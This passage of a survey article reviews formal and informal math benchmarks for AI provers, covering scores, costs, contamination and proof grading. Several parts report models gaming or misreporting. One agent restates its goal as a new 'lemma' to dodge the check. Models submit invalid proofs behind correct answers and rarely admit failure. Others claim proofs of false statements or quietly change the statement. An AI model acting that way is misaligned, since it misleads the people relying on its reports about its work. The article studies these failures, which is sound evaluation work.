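| Hilbert | 70.0% | 1,840 runs |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 87.9% | Ten days on an H20 chip per problem |

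The number of tokens used in "one run" can differ especially widely between agents. Requena and colleagues estimate that their agent used about a hundredth as many tokens as Hilbert, an agent that splits a theorem into smaller parts, for nearly the same score. Token counts can also mislead because tokens differ in price. *h1* notes that an output token can cost up to 100 times as much as an input token the provider has already stored. Dollars are a better common unit, although prices change. *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, calculates costs from the public prices on the date of the test.

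Even a dollar limit needs explanation if it changes during the test. Logical Intelligence ran its prover on PutnamBench with a limit of $100 per problem, then reran the unsolved problems at $300. A third run at $1,000 solved 31 of the remaining 35. Rerunning only the unsolved problems saves money, but the combined score reflects a budget of up to $1,400 per problem over three runs. The score from the $100 run alone would have been lower.

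Once several systems reach the maximum score, cost and time are the main differences left. *LEAP* (2026) lists three agents that proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, in total times of 822, 2,682 and 3,889 minutes. These times don't show which design is best, because the agents used different models and settings. The slowest, Numina-Lean-Agent, ran nothing in parallel.

### Who chose the settings

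People can influence a result without writing any of the proof. Numina-Lean-Agent combines Claude Code with Lean tools, a search engine for theorems and a separate system that writes proofs in English. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent*, report that the agent solved 4 of the 12 Putnam problems without the English prover and 11 with it. The last problem, A5, required adding a subagent, a separate model session with its own task, to work on the hardest lemma in isolation.

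The paper gives an approximate budget of $50 for most problems, $300 for B6 and $1,000 for A5. It also mentions "several previous experiments" in which the model got stuck on that lemma in A5. In January 2026 Joseph Myers asked in the announcement's forum thread who had made these choices, and when. He described three possibilities:

- Everyone had left the system unchanged since before the competition, and it chose its own budgets and methods.
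- People chose the settings after seeing the problems, but ran the system only once.
- People ran the system several times and adjusted the settings after looking at the results.

Myers considered the first a genuine AI solution. He thought the third seemed much more like a collaboration between people and AI, whether or not the people also drew on solutions they already knew.

Junqi Liu, one of the paper's authors, replied in the same thread that the team had calculated the budgets after the proofs were complete, and that the agent had decided by itself to separate the difficult lemma (Liu 2026, *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*). The "budgets" were therefore costs that did not limit the search, and they can't show how many problems the agent would have solved with $50 for each.

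The reply doesn't fully answer Myers's question. The agent may have chosen to isolate the lemma, but the paper describes the subagent as a strategy the team adopted because earlier experiments failed. Those failures don't make the proof invalid, but they make it weaker evidence that the same system would solve a new problem of similar difficulty without help.

Baudart and colleagues reported clearer conditions for their Rocq experiment on the same competition. They published the single prompt used for all 12 problems, turned off web search and let the agent run for about three days. People intervened only to restart it after crashes and pauses caused by usage limits.

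### What a report has to state

For readers to judge whether two scores are comparable, each report should state:

- the exact versions of the benchmark, the proof assistant and its library
- the acceptance rule, including the permitted axioms, the treatment of `native_decide` and the program that compared the proved theorem with the original
- everything the prover received or could use, such as the English problem, the correct answer, an informal proof, web search and separate lemmas
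- the model's version and reasoning setting, and the limits on attempts, turns, time and money for each problem
- what happens to a finished proof that the model hasn't submitted when it reaches a limit
- every run, including failed ones, and anything that people changed between runs

Software can record some of this automatically. *Lean Eval*, for example, stores the Lean version and the exact benchmark version with each result. The number of abandoned runs is harder to verify, because only the team that ran them knows how many there were.

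Two different tests aren't equivalent even when their conditions are fully disclosed. Researchers need to keep the harness and budget the same to compare models, and use the same model to compare harnesses. *h1* makes both kinds of comparison this way and counts the problems solved within a given cost per problem. Counting at several costs is more informative than reporting a single percentage, because one prover may do better at $1 per problem and another at $100.

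## How scores rose from 2021 to 2026 and what raised them

When PutnamBench appeared in July 2024, none of the methods that Tsoukalas and colleagues tested solved more than 1 per cent of it. By the end of October 2026, provers had solved every problem in miniF2F, PutnamBench and the current ProofBench test set.

The table below gives the main steps. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) collected most of the miniF2F figures from the original papers, and *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) did the same for PutnamBench. The latest miniF2F result is from *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026).

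| Benchmark | Date | System | Score | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | Sept 2021 | GPT-f | 29.2% | 8 attempts |
| | May 2022 | HyperTree Proof Search | 41.0% | 64 attempts |
| | Aug 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 63.5% | 32 searches, 6,400 generations each |
| | Apr 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | 8,192 attempts |
| | July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 99.6% | No total disclosed |
| | June 2026 | Goedel-Architect | 100% | One run for 242 problems, extra help on two |
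| PutnamBench | July 2024 | GPT-4o | 1 of 640 | 10 attempts |
| | July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 331 of 657 | No total disclosed |
| | Aug 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 of 644 | 184 attempts |
| | Sept 2025 | Hilbert | 462 of 660 | 1,840 runs |
| | Jan 2026 | Aleph | 668 of 672 | Three runs, with limits of $100, $300 and $1,000 |
| | Aug 2026 | Aleph | 672 of 672 | The same, plus a $500 run for the last few |
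| ProofBench | Mar 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.5% of 200 | 40 turns |
| | Oct 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 | 100% of 100 | 40 turns |
| | Oct 2026 | AlephProver | 100% of 100 | $500 and 24 hours per problem |

Jiang and colleagues warn against reading such a list as a ranking, because the teams used different versions of Lean, different versions of the statements, and different budgets. Even the perfect miniF2F score combines results from two procedures. Goedel-Architect proved 242 of the 244 problems in its normal mode. For the other two, Chung and colleagues made several more attempts that started from an English proof by Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of these was the 2007 IMO shortlist problem that miniF2F mislabels as an IMO problem. Hilbert had also failed to prove it, and it was the only problem that Seed-Prover missed.

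The rise from 33.5 to 100 per cent on ProofBench doesn't measure the improvement exactly, because the two scores come from different versions of the benchmark. Ravi and colleagues tested models on 200 problems, while the October table is for version 1.1, which has a private set of 100. Vals AI states that scores from different versions are not comparable. The October table alone still shows a large improvement on a fixed set of problems. A preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro from February 2026 scored 26 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon scored 99. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 77 and its successor, Sonnet 5.5, scored 100. These models all had the same tools and 40 turns, so the gains came from the models.

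On the older benchmarks, the methods changed along with the models.

### Searching one tactic at a time

GPT-f and many later provers built a proof one tactic at a time, as ASTactic had done in Coq. ASTactic followed one sequence of tactics until it failed. GPT-f used best-first search, which stores the proof state each successful tactic produces and then extends the one that looks most promising, even if it is on another branch.

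HyperTree Proof Search replaced best-first search with Monte Carlo tree search, which returns more often to branches that have gone well but still sometimes tries neglected ones. Later systems used better models and searched far more. HunyuanProver reached 68.4 per cent on miniF2F in December 2024 with 600 passes of up to 400 search iterations each. Two months later, BFS-Prover averaged 70.8 per cent with a single configuration.

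This method catches a bad step immediately, but it works without an overall plan, and the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length. If the model proposes 16 tactics at each step, there are 4,096 possible sequences of three tactics and about a trillion of ten. A good model can ignore nearly all of them, but the method still works best for short proofs, which many miniF2F problems have.

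### Training on the checker's verdict

Other provers write the whole proof before Lean checks any of it. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) gives DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 as an example. Its developers first trained it to imitate a large collection of synthetic Lean proofs and then used reinforcement learning, which works roughly as follows:

1. The model receives a theorem and writes several complete proofs.
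2. Lean checks them. An accepted proof earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0.
3. The training program adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write proofs like the accepted ones.
4. The process repeats over a large set of theorems.

One common rule compares each proof's reward with the average for the same theorem. Suppose the model writes eight proofs and Lean accepts two. The average reward is 0.25, so training reinforces each accepted proof with a weight of 0.75 and discourages each rejected one with a weight of 0.25. If Lean accepts or rejects all eight, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that theorem. Developers therefore need many theorems that the model can prove only some of the time. The first Goedel-Prover got its theorems by autoformalization, while another system, STP, generates conjectures and then tries to prove them.

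No person has to mark the proofs, so this kind of training can run on a very large scale. Training and large numbers of attempts at each problem together raised miniF2F scores to about 90 per cent. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 74.6 per cent of the test set with four attempts at each problem and 92.2 per cent with 8,192.

PutnamBench was much harder for these provers. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 47 of 657 problems and Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 86 of 644. One likely reason is the length of the proofs. Aleph's successful PutnamBench proofs average 924 lines. If a prover had a 99.5 per cent chance of getting each line right, and its errors were independent, only about 1 per cent of its 924-line proofs would be free of errors.

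Seed-Prover, from ByteDance, did far better by revising its proofs and working from sketches. It solved 331 PutnamBench problems in July 2025, and its successor, Seed-Prover 1.5, reached 87.9 per cent. ByteDance has released neither the model nor the full system, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from training and how much from revision. Seed-Prover also reportedly solved five of the six problems on the 2025 IMO, but Myers pointed out on a Lean forum that a separate geometry program had solved one of the five, apparently without Lean.

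### Planning in English and splitting the theorem

In 2024, Tsoukalas and colleagues predicted that progress on PutnamBench would require breakthroughs in two areas: planning proofs and inventing lemmas, and finding and using results in existing libraries. Hilbert, built by researchers at Apple and the University of California, San Diego, does both. It combines a general language model with a specialized prover, which in the best version were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2.

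1. The prover makes four direct attempts at the theorem. If Lean accepts one, the work is done.
2. Otherwise the reasoner writes search queries, picks useful theorems from the Mathlib results and writes a detailed proof in English.
3. The reasoner turns the English proof into a Lean sketch, a proof with several intermediate claims that each end in `sorry`. Lean checks that the theorem would follow if the claims were true.
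4. Each claim becomes a separate lemma, and the prover makes four attempts at it.
5. If these fail, the reasoner considers whether the lemma is true and correctly stated. If it finds a fault, it returns to the sketch and corrects it. If not, it tries to write a short proof itself, using Lean's error messages to repair it.
6. Hilbert splits any lemma that is still unproved in the same way, up to five levels deep. Once it has a proof of every lemma, it joins them into a proof of the theorem.

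For Putnam problem 2012 A3, whose answer is f(x) = √(1 − x²), a sketch might have three claims: that this function satisfies the equation, that any solution equals it strictly between −1 and 1, and that any solution also equals it at the two endpoints. A prover that could never write the whole argument might be able to prove each claim separately.

In Varambally and colleagues' tests on miniF2F, the prover solved about 75 per cent of the problems without splitting and 98.4 per cent with two levels of it. Searching Mathlib raised the score only from 97.9 to 99.2 per cent, but there was little room for a larger gain. It also cut the average number of calls to the reasoner on the harder problems from 862 to 548.

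Splitting problems into parts didn't help much on PutnamBench unless the reasoner was strong. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the reasoner, Hilbert solved 88 of 660 problems, about as many as Goedel-Prover-V2 solved alone. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it solved 462. The procedure and the prover were the same, so the large gain in 2025 depended on a general model that could work out the mathematics and divide it sensibly. But the reasoner also writes some Lean, so part of the difference may reflect how well the two models write code.

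LEAP, an agent from Google, uses only Gemini 3.1 Pro, without a specialized prover. It stores lemmas in a shared graph, so a lemma proved in one part of the search can be used in all the others. *LEAP* tests the effect of this sharing on Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. Sharing lemmas raised the score from 73.3 to 83.3 per cent on the easier half of the problems and from 40.0 to 56.7 per cent on the harder half.

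LEAP also uses a language model to judge whether each proposed split makes the problem easier. Lean can't determine this, because a theorem does follow from a "lemma" that restates it. When the researchers removed the language model's check, LEAP failed at Putnam problem 2025 A5 in all eight attempts, whereas the full system had solved it in two. In one failed attempt, it unfolded the definitions in a goal, folded them up again and proposed the original goal as a new lemma. The example is persuasive, but the researchers ran the comparison on only one problem.

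In one comparison, a general model made better use of Lean's error messages than a specialized prover did. On the easier half of Lean-IMO-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 20.0 per cent of the problems with 128 independent attempts, but 36.6 per cent with one attempt that it could revise up to 20 times. Goedel-Prover-V2's score fell from 10.0 per cent to 6.6 under the same change. Specialized provers can still repair proofs. Goedel-Prover-V2's developers designed it to correct its own work, and on miniF2F it solved 92.6 per cent of the problems with self-correction and 1,024 attempts, slightly more than with 8,192 attempts and no correction. The olympiad-style problems in Lean-IMO-Bench may have been too hard for it.

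As the general models improved, elaborate procedures became less necessary. In *The Three Horsemen*, Patel (2025) tested ordinary coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex on PutnamBench, with little more than an instruction to replace the `sorry` and compile the file. The best set-up proved 213 problems, more than twice as many as Goedel-Prover-V2 but fewer than half of Hilbert's total. Adding Lean tools or an English proof as a hint made very little difference. Less than a year later, three Claude models got perfect scores on ProofBench with only a search tool and a way to run Lean.

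### What a proof costs

Logical Intelligence reports that Aleph's 672 PutnamBench proofs cost $49,713.80 in total, an average of $73.98 each. The cheapest cost nine cents and the most expensive $1,468.74. These costs include failed attempts, except those made before the company corrected a faulty statement. The average proof took about six hours and 2,538 calls to Lean and contained 18 lemmas and theorems.

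Thirty-five difficult problems, 5 per cent of the benchmark, accounted for about 30 per cent of the cost. The first run solved 500 of the 660 problems then in the set, and the second brought the total to 637. The third run solved 31 more at an average cost of $349.46 each, including earlier failed attempts, and the last four cost another $4,336 in total.

Formal proofs can be long even when the idea is simple. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) discusses the Lean proofs that its system AxiomProver wrote for the 2025 Putnam competition. Problem A5 asks which patterns of rises and falls occur in the largest number of permutations. AxiomProver and the company's mathematicians both cut a permutation at its largest or smallest element and treated the two pieces separately. The argument takes a couple of paragraphs in English, but the Lean proof has 2,054 lines. In another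 problem, a fact about positivity that a person would find simple took more than 60 lines.

General models now write proofs for much less than Aleph's average, although the benchmarks differ:

| Benchmark | System | Solved | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | Aleph | 100% | $73.98 |
| PutnamBench | Requena and colleagues' agent | 54.7% | $12.60 |
| PutnamBench | Goedel-Architect | 75.6% | $0.44 |
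| ProofBench | AlephProver | 100% | $9.35 |
| ProofBench | Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | $2.70 |
| ProofBench | Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | $0.96 |
| ProofBench | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | $0.56 |
| ProofBench | GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | $0.23 |

Aleph's $73.98 and Sonnet's $0.56 aren't directly comparable, because Logical Intelligence's system cost only about an eighth as much per problem on ProofBench as on PutnamBench. Much of the gap therefore comes from differences between the problems or from improvements to the system between the tests. On the same 100 ProofBench problems, AlephProver cost about 17 times as much as Claude Sonnet 5.5. That comparison is also rough, since AlephProver isn't on general sale and its figure is what Logical Intelligence billed Vals AI.

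Goedel-Architect better shows how far costs have fallen on PutnamBench. It runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive open-weight model. It first writes a blueprint of all the definitions and lemmas leading to the theorem, then tries to prove the lemmas in parallel and revises the whole blueprint around the failures. The first blueprints led to proofs of 200 problems, and 16 rounds of revision raised this to 508, at a total cost of $294. A further effort, which used English proofs as a guide and made up to four attempts per problem, raised the number to 597 and cost $986.

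Chung and colleagues estimate that a single run of Hilbert on the same benchmark would cost about $163,000, or $244 per problem. They are a competing team, but their estimate is probably too low, because it is based on the computation that Varambally and colleagues reported for successful proofs. Some of the saving comes from the cheaper model, so the ratio of the two costs doesn't measure the value of blueprints.

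Harder theorems are still expensive to prove. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 that proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. On FormalQualBench, a set of 23 harder theorems, it proved 10, at an average of $118 and two hours each.

### Whether memorized solutions explain the rise

Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data, could inflate any of these scores. A model may have seen a Lean proof of the theorem, which it could copy, or a solution in English, which would give it the idea but not the code. To limit exposure to Lean proofs, PutnamBench asks users to keep theirs private, but it can do nothing about English solutions to old Putnam problems, which have been public for decades.

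A model can't have memorized solutions to problems from a new competition, although some may resemble older problems. On 6 December 2025, an official proctor gave the Putnam problems to Axiom Math's team after each half of the exam had begun, and AxiomProver proved 8 of the 12 before the exam ended. According to the company's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the system proved the remaining four, A5, A6, B4 and B6, over the following days. By then people could have posted solutions online, so these four are slightly weaker evidence.

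Some of the proofs also look unlike anything a person would publish. For B4, an inequality about the entries of a matrix, AxiomProver wrote 1,061 lines of case analysis on rows and columns, while one of Axiom's mathematicians solved it with an argument that fits in one picture.

The running times on Axiom Math's list are harder to interpret. B5 is listed as solved during the exam with a time of 354 minutes, but that half of the exam lasts only three hours. The figures may combine the times of several agents working in parallel, which would also affect the comparison of total times with LEAP and Numina-Lean-Agent.

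Later perfect scores on the same 12 problems are less convincing by themselves, because Axiom published its Lean proofs in January 2026 and later models may have memorized them. But *LEAP* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 12 when it could plan, split the theorems and use Lean's feedback, and none when it had to write each proof in one go, even with 128 attempts. A model that had memorized the proofs should have reproduced at least one.

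Knowing a solution in English may not help a model much unless it works within an agent. On Lean-IMO-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 20.0 per cent of the easier half and 3.3 per cent of the harder half in 128 one-shot attempts, whether or not it received a correct English proof. An agent can make better use of an English proof. Goedel-Architect solved 89 more PutnamBench problems when it had English proofs and extra attempts. Partly remembered solutions to old Putnam problems could therefore have helped some of the agents that scored well on PutnamBench, but nobody has measured by how much.

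Another way to test for memorization is to change familiar material. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) used the Natural Number Game, a popular set of Lean exercises that builds up arithmetic from basic axioms. Li replaced characters in the names of all definitions, operations and theorems, at five levels from slight changes to complete randomness. A name such as `add_comm`, which indicates that the theorem concerns the order of addition, became a meaningless string. The logic stayed the same, and the prompt included every definition and earlier theorem the model needed.

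Five models tried the 68 problems five times at each level. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did significantly worse when the names changed. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed no significant drop in accuracy. But all five models took longer, so the familiar names had evidently helped all of them.

Li interprets the result as evidence that reasoning models can work from logical structure alone. This is plausible, but the experiment is small and the exercises are much easier than Putnam problems. GPT-5's result was close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.086), so a larger test might have found a drop. A model could also recognize ordinary arithmetic under the new names, though Li saw no model do so explicitly.

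*Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) applies a similar idea to miniF2F, using 488 altered versions of its problems. All four of the provers tested, two of them versions of Goedel-Prover-V2, failed on 9.0 per cent of the original problems and 13.9 per cent of the altered ones. Some of the altered problems may be harder, so memorization can account for at most a few points of this difference. All four solved about 82 per cent of the altered set, compared with 83 per cent of the original. Their scores would have fallen much further if they had mostly been reproducing memorized proofs.

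The results on new olympiad problems are less clear. Chung and colleagues tested Goedel-Architect on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after the training cutoff of every model in the system. It solved three of the six problems, all with the help of English proofs from Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is well below its 88.8 per cent on PutnamBench. The models may have seen PutnamBench problems in training, but olympiad problems could also simply be harder for the system, which solved only four of six on the 2025 IMO. Six problems are too few to tell which explanation is right.

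ProofBench offers some protection against memorization because its test problems are private. Models may have been trained on English solutions to many of these textbook and exam problems, but the Lean statements are new. Much the same textbooks were available for training the older models, which scored far lower on the same problems. Memorized proofs are therefore unlikely to explain the jump from 26 to 99 per cent between two generations of Gemini, unless developers trained on test problems that passed through their services.

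## How informal competition benchmarks mark answers and proofs

An informal benchmark has no kernel to check proofs, so a program compares the final answer with a key, or a person or language model marks the whole proof. The two methods can rank the same models quite differently.

### Comparing an answer with a key

AIME has the simplest kind of answer key because every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. In other competitions, the answer may be a fraction, a root or a list, and there may be several correct ways to write it. If the answer in the key is 2√2, the marking program must also accept √8.

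MathArena is a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT that tests models on competitions soon after they take place. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues explain in *MathArena* (2025) that each model has to put its answer in a marked box. A program then converts the answer into a symbolic expression and checks whether it equals the correct answer. A language model separately makes the same comparison, and a person reviews any case where the two disagree.

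A model can lose points for formatting alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never put its answer in the box, so the MathArena team added a second prompt that asks for the answer again. As the questions got harder, the marking program needed more and more manual help, and in August 2026 a language model replaced it. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, report that this model correctly judged 99.65 per cent of earlier responses.

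FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs with OpenAI's support, is a much harder final-answer test. Its Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4 is at research level. The model can run Python code and submits an answer of a specified type through a separate tool. This marking has also failed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a grader fault discovered in January 2026 had affected earlier scores on one problem, which GPT-5.2 Pro had in fact solved.

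Errors in the problems and answer keys were far more common. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The June revision corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). These 147 problems were 42 per cent of the original 350, so a benchmark in ordinary language can need as much repair as a formal one.

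Even with an error-free answer key, marking only the final answer doesn't show whether the reasoning is valid. Suppose a question asks for the sum of the first 100 odd numbers. A model could calculate the first few sums, 1, 4, 9 and 16, extrapolate from the pattern of squares and answer 10,000. It would get full credit without proving that the pattern continues. The same method can give a wrong answer on other problems. When chords join every pair of points on a circle, they divide it into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points, but the maximum for six points is 31, not 32.

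### Marking a proof against a scheme

An IMO problem is worth 7 points and a Putnam problem 10. A marking scheme sets out how many points each part of a solution earns. At the IMO, officials called coordinators write the scheme. Evan Chen, who has been one, says they first try the problem themselves, then discuss possible solutions. They do this before seeing any contestants' work, so they must predict which approaches contestants will take. Chen's team could once classify every optimal strategy mathematically, which made the job easier, but the first draft still took most of a day.

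Problem 1 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) shows what a marker has to check. Given positive integers k and d, the task is to prove that for every large enough odd number n, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d. For example, if k = 2 and n = 7, the base is 14. Since 49 = 3 × 14 + 7, the digits are 3 and 7. One proof goes as follows:

1. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0. Because nᵏ is less than (2n)ᵏ, the last possible position is k − 1. The digit in position i is nr/2ⁱ, rounded down, where r is the remainder when n^(k−i−1) is divided by 2^(i+1).
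2. Every power of an odd number is odd, so r can't be 0 and must be at least 1.
3. Each digit is therefore at least n/2^(k−1), rounded down.
4. If n is greater than 2^(k−1)(d + 1), every digit is at least d + 1.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, print the start of a marking scheme for this problem. The scheme's first item gives one of the seven points for a closed formula for each digit, which is step 1 above. Someone who finds the formula and then gets stuck can still earn that point, though the same attempt would score zero in Lean.

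Step 2 is short but essential. The result can fail when n is even. For example, if n is 10 and k is 3, the base is 20 and 1,000 has the digits 2, 10 and 0. A proof that never uses the fact that n is odd must be wrong, even if it looks convincing. The marker has to notice the omission and decide how much of the remaining argument depends on it. Ospanov and colleagues deducted more points for errors in fundamental steps, such as working in base 2n, because one such error usually loses points under several items.

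The best markers are usually the competition's own. The organisers of the 2025 Putnam competition let their official graders mark six sets of solutions from AI systems, using the same rubrics as for students. The graders knew the solutions came from AI but not which system had written each one. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, running in a system that generates and checks proofs, scored 86 per cent, which would have put it among the top three human contestants. To avoid bias, the organisers of the Miklós Schweitzer competition in Hungary didn't tell the jury that some entries came from AI.

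### Correct answers without valid proofs

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, measured how often a correct answer comes with a valid proof. Their corpus contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems, mostly at high-school level. The 13 graders had competed at the IMO or reached the final stages of selection for it. They marked each proof as correct or incorrect and explained why. The corpus also includes a comparison with Lean provers on PutnamBench problems.

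The team compared answers with proofs on 112 MathArena problems. They asked the models for full solutions, and graders read only those that ended in the correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy, but only 59.5 per cent of o3's answers came with a valid proof. When the team required both a correct answer and a valid proof, o3's accuracy fell by almost 30 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 8 per cent.

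Models also rarely acknowledged that they couldn't solve a problem, doing so in only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the corpus. All but five of these came from o3, the model with the largest gap between answers and proofs. Even o3 was more likely to submit a wrong proof than to acknowledge failure.

MathArena's 2025 results show a similar gap between final-answer and proof scores. Grok 4 averaged 90.4 per cent on four final-answer competitions and GPT-5 averaged 91.3. On the proofs of the 2025 IMO, Grok 4 scored 5 points out of 42 and GPT-5 scored 16. Many of Grok 4's first attempts gave little more than a final answer.

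Proof scores then rose very quickly, but the two measures still disagreed in 2026:

| Model | Final-answer competitions | USAMO 2026 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.4 on answers but much lower on proofs. The two columns use different problems, and the USAMO has only six, so small gaps in score mean little. The Open Proof Corpus is better evidence of the divergence between answers and proofs because it compares both on the same problems.

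### How far graders agree

For the Open Proof Corpus, two people independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4 per cent of them. If each grader makes mistakes independently at a rate p, two graders agree with probability (1 − p)² + p². Setting this equal to 0.904 gives an error rate of about 5 per cent. The real rate may be higher, because most disagreements arose when one grader overlooked an error, and two graders who overlook the same error still agree.

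Agreement is harder to reach on a scale from 0 to 7. Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO and had two experts mark the 48 results. The experts gave exactly the same mark to 58 per cent of the solutions, and marks within one point of each other to 85 per cent. The team's main measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/49

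Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one grader gives i points and the other gives j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often this would happen by chance. A disagreement of three points counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The experts' kappa was 0.76.

In 2025, the best model judges seemed to match human graders, at least on pass or fail decisions. On 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3 per cent of the time, or 90.8 per cent when it took a majority vote of five tries. GPT-4.1 agreed 61.4 per cent of the time, which is less than the 64 per cent a judge would have scored by rejecting every proof, since only 36 per cent were correct. Models were generally worse at judging their own proofs than those of other models.

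Ospanov and colleagues' results from October 2026 are less encouraging. None of the 14 models they tested reached a kappa of 0.70 when marking the 48 solutions, even with a reference solution and the marking scheme. Without them, the highest kappa was 0.53. This may be a harder test than ordinary grading, because planted errors in an otherwise correct proof are probably harder to spot than the mistakes models usually make.

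The MathArena team had better results with a jury of three models on the 2026 USAMO. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the marking schemes from several reference solutions. Some drafts were so rigid that they excluded small variations on valid approaches, and people had to rewrite much of them. Each judge then marked every proof, and the final grade was the lowest of the three marks, because model judges tend to be generous. If the marks were too far apart, the judges saw one another's comments and marked again. People reviewed all the results:

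| Proofs by | Human review | Jury | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

The choice of judge matters, since Claude's score would have been 19 points too high with Gemini as the only judge. The jury's marks closely matched those of the human reviewers, but the reviewers could read the jury's explanations, so their marks were not an independent check. For the two geometry problems, which many models solved with pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the jury had found every error.

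*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that, when judging whether a proof passes or fails, the best cheap open-weight models agree with human graders as well as frontier models do, at 1 to 10 per cent of the cost. Requiring several verdicts to be unanimous before accepting a proof reduces the share of accepted proofs that are wrong, but a majority vote accepts more of the correct ones.

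Even an imperfect judge can help a model choose among its own attempts. On 60 hard problems in the Open Proof Corpus, a single proof by o4-mini was correct 26 per cent of the time. When o4-mini compared eight of its proofs in pairs and picked the one it judged best, that proof was correct 47 per cent of the time.

### Asking for a proof of a false claim

BrokenArXiv, another MathArena benchmark, avoids the problem of checking proofs. Each item is a claim that a recent paper has refuted, and the prompt asks the model to try to prove it. Any supposed proof must be wrong, so the judge only has to classify what the model did:

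| Points | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Claims to have proved the false statement |
| 1 | Proves a changed statement without admitting the change |
| 2 | Admits to changing the statement, or to having no complete proof |
| 3 | Points out that the statement is false |

A response gets at most 1 point if the changed statement still contradicts the paper. In a sample of 100 responses, the model judge and a person agreed on 95, and the person was wrong in three of the five disagreements.

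A model that declined every proof would score 66.7 per cent, and no open model had beaten this by October 2026. In 168 responses to the August edition, GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have proved a false statement. It identified the statement as false 77 times and said that it couldn't prove it the other 91 times. This is a large change from the results for models in the Open Proof Corpus, although the prompts and problems differ.

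### New competitions and private problems

MathArena avoids contamination by testing models within hours or days of a new competition. Its leaderboard also flags any model released after the competition it is tested on.

To measure the effect of contamination, Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models did 10 to 20 percentage points better on the 2024 problems than their 2025 results predicted, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, did about 40 points better. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less famous competition run by Harvard and MIT students. This is strong evidence that contamination had inflated scores on the 2024 AIME.

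New competitions can still contain problems that resemble older ones. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online, though most of the eight were easy. A single competition also has few problems, so a small difference in scores doesn't reliably show which of two models is better. Because the competitions have become too easy for models, MathArena now also takes final-answer questions from new research papers every month and retires each set after three months.

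According to systems-analysis.ru, the revised version of FrontierMath has 338 problems, of which 12 are public, and the main scores use only the private ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that models may search the web during the test because the problems aren't online and looking up papers is part of ordinary research.

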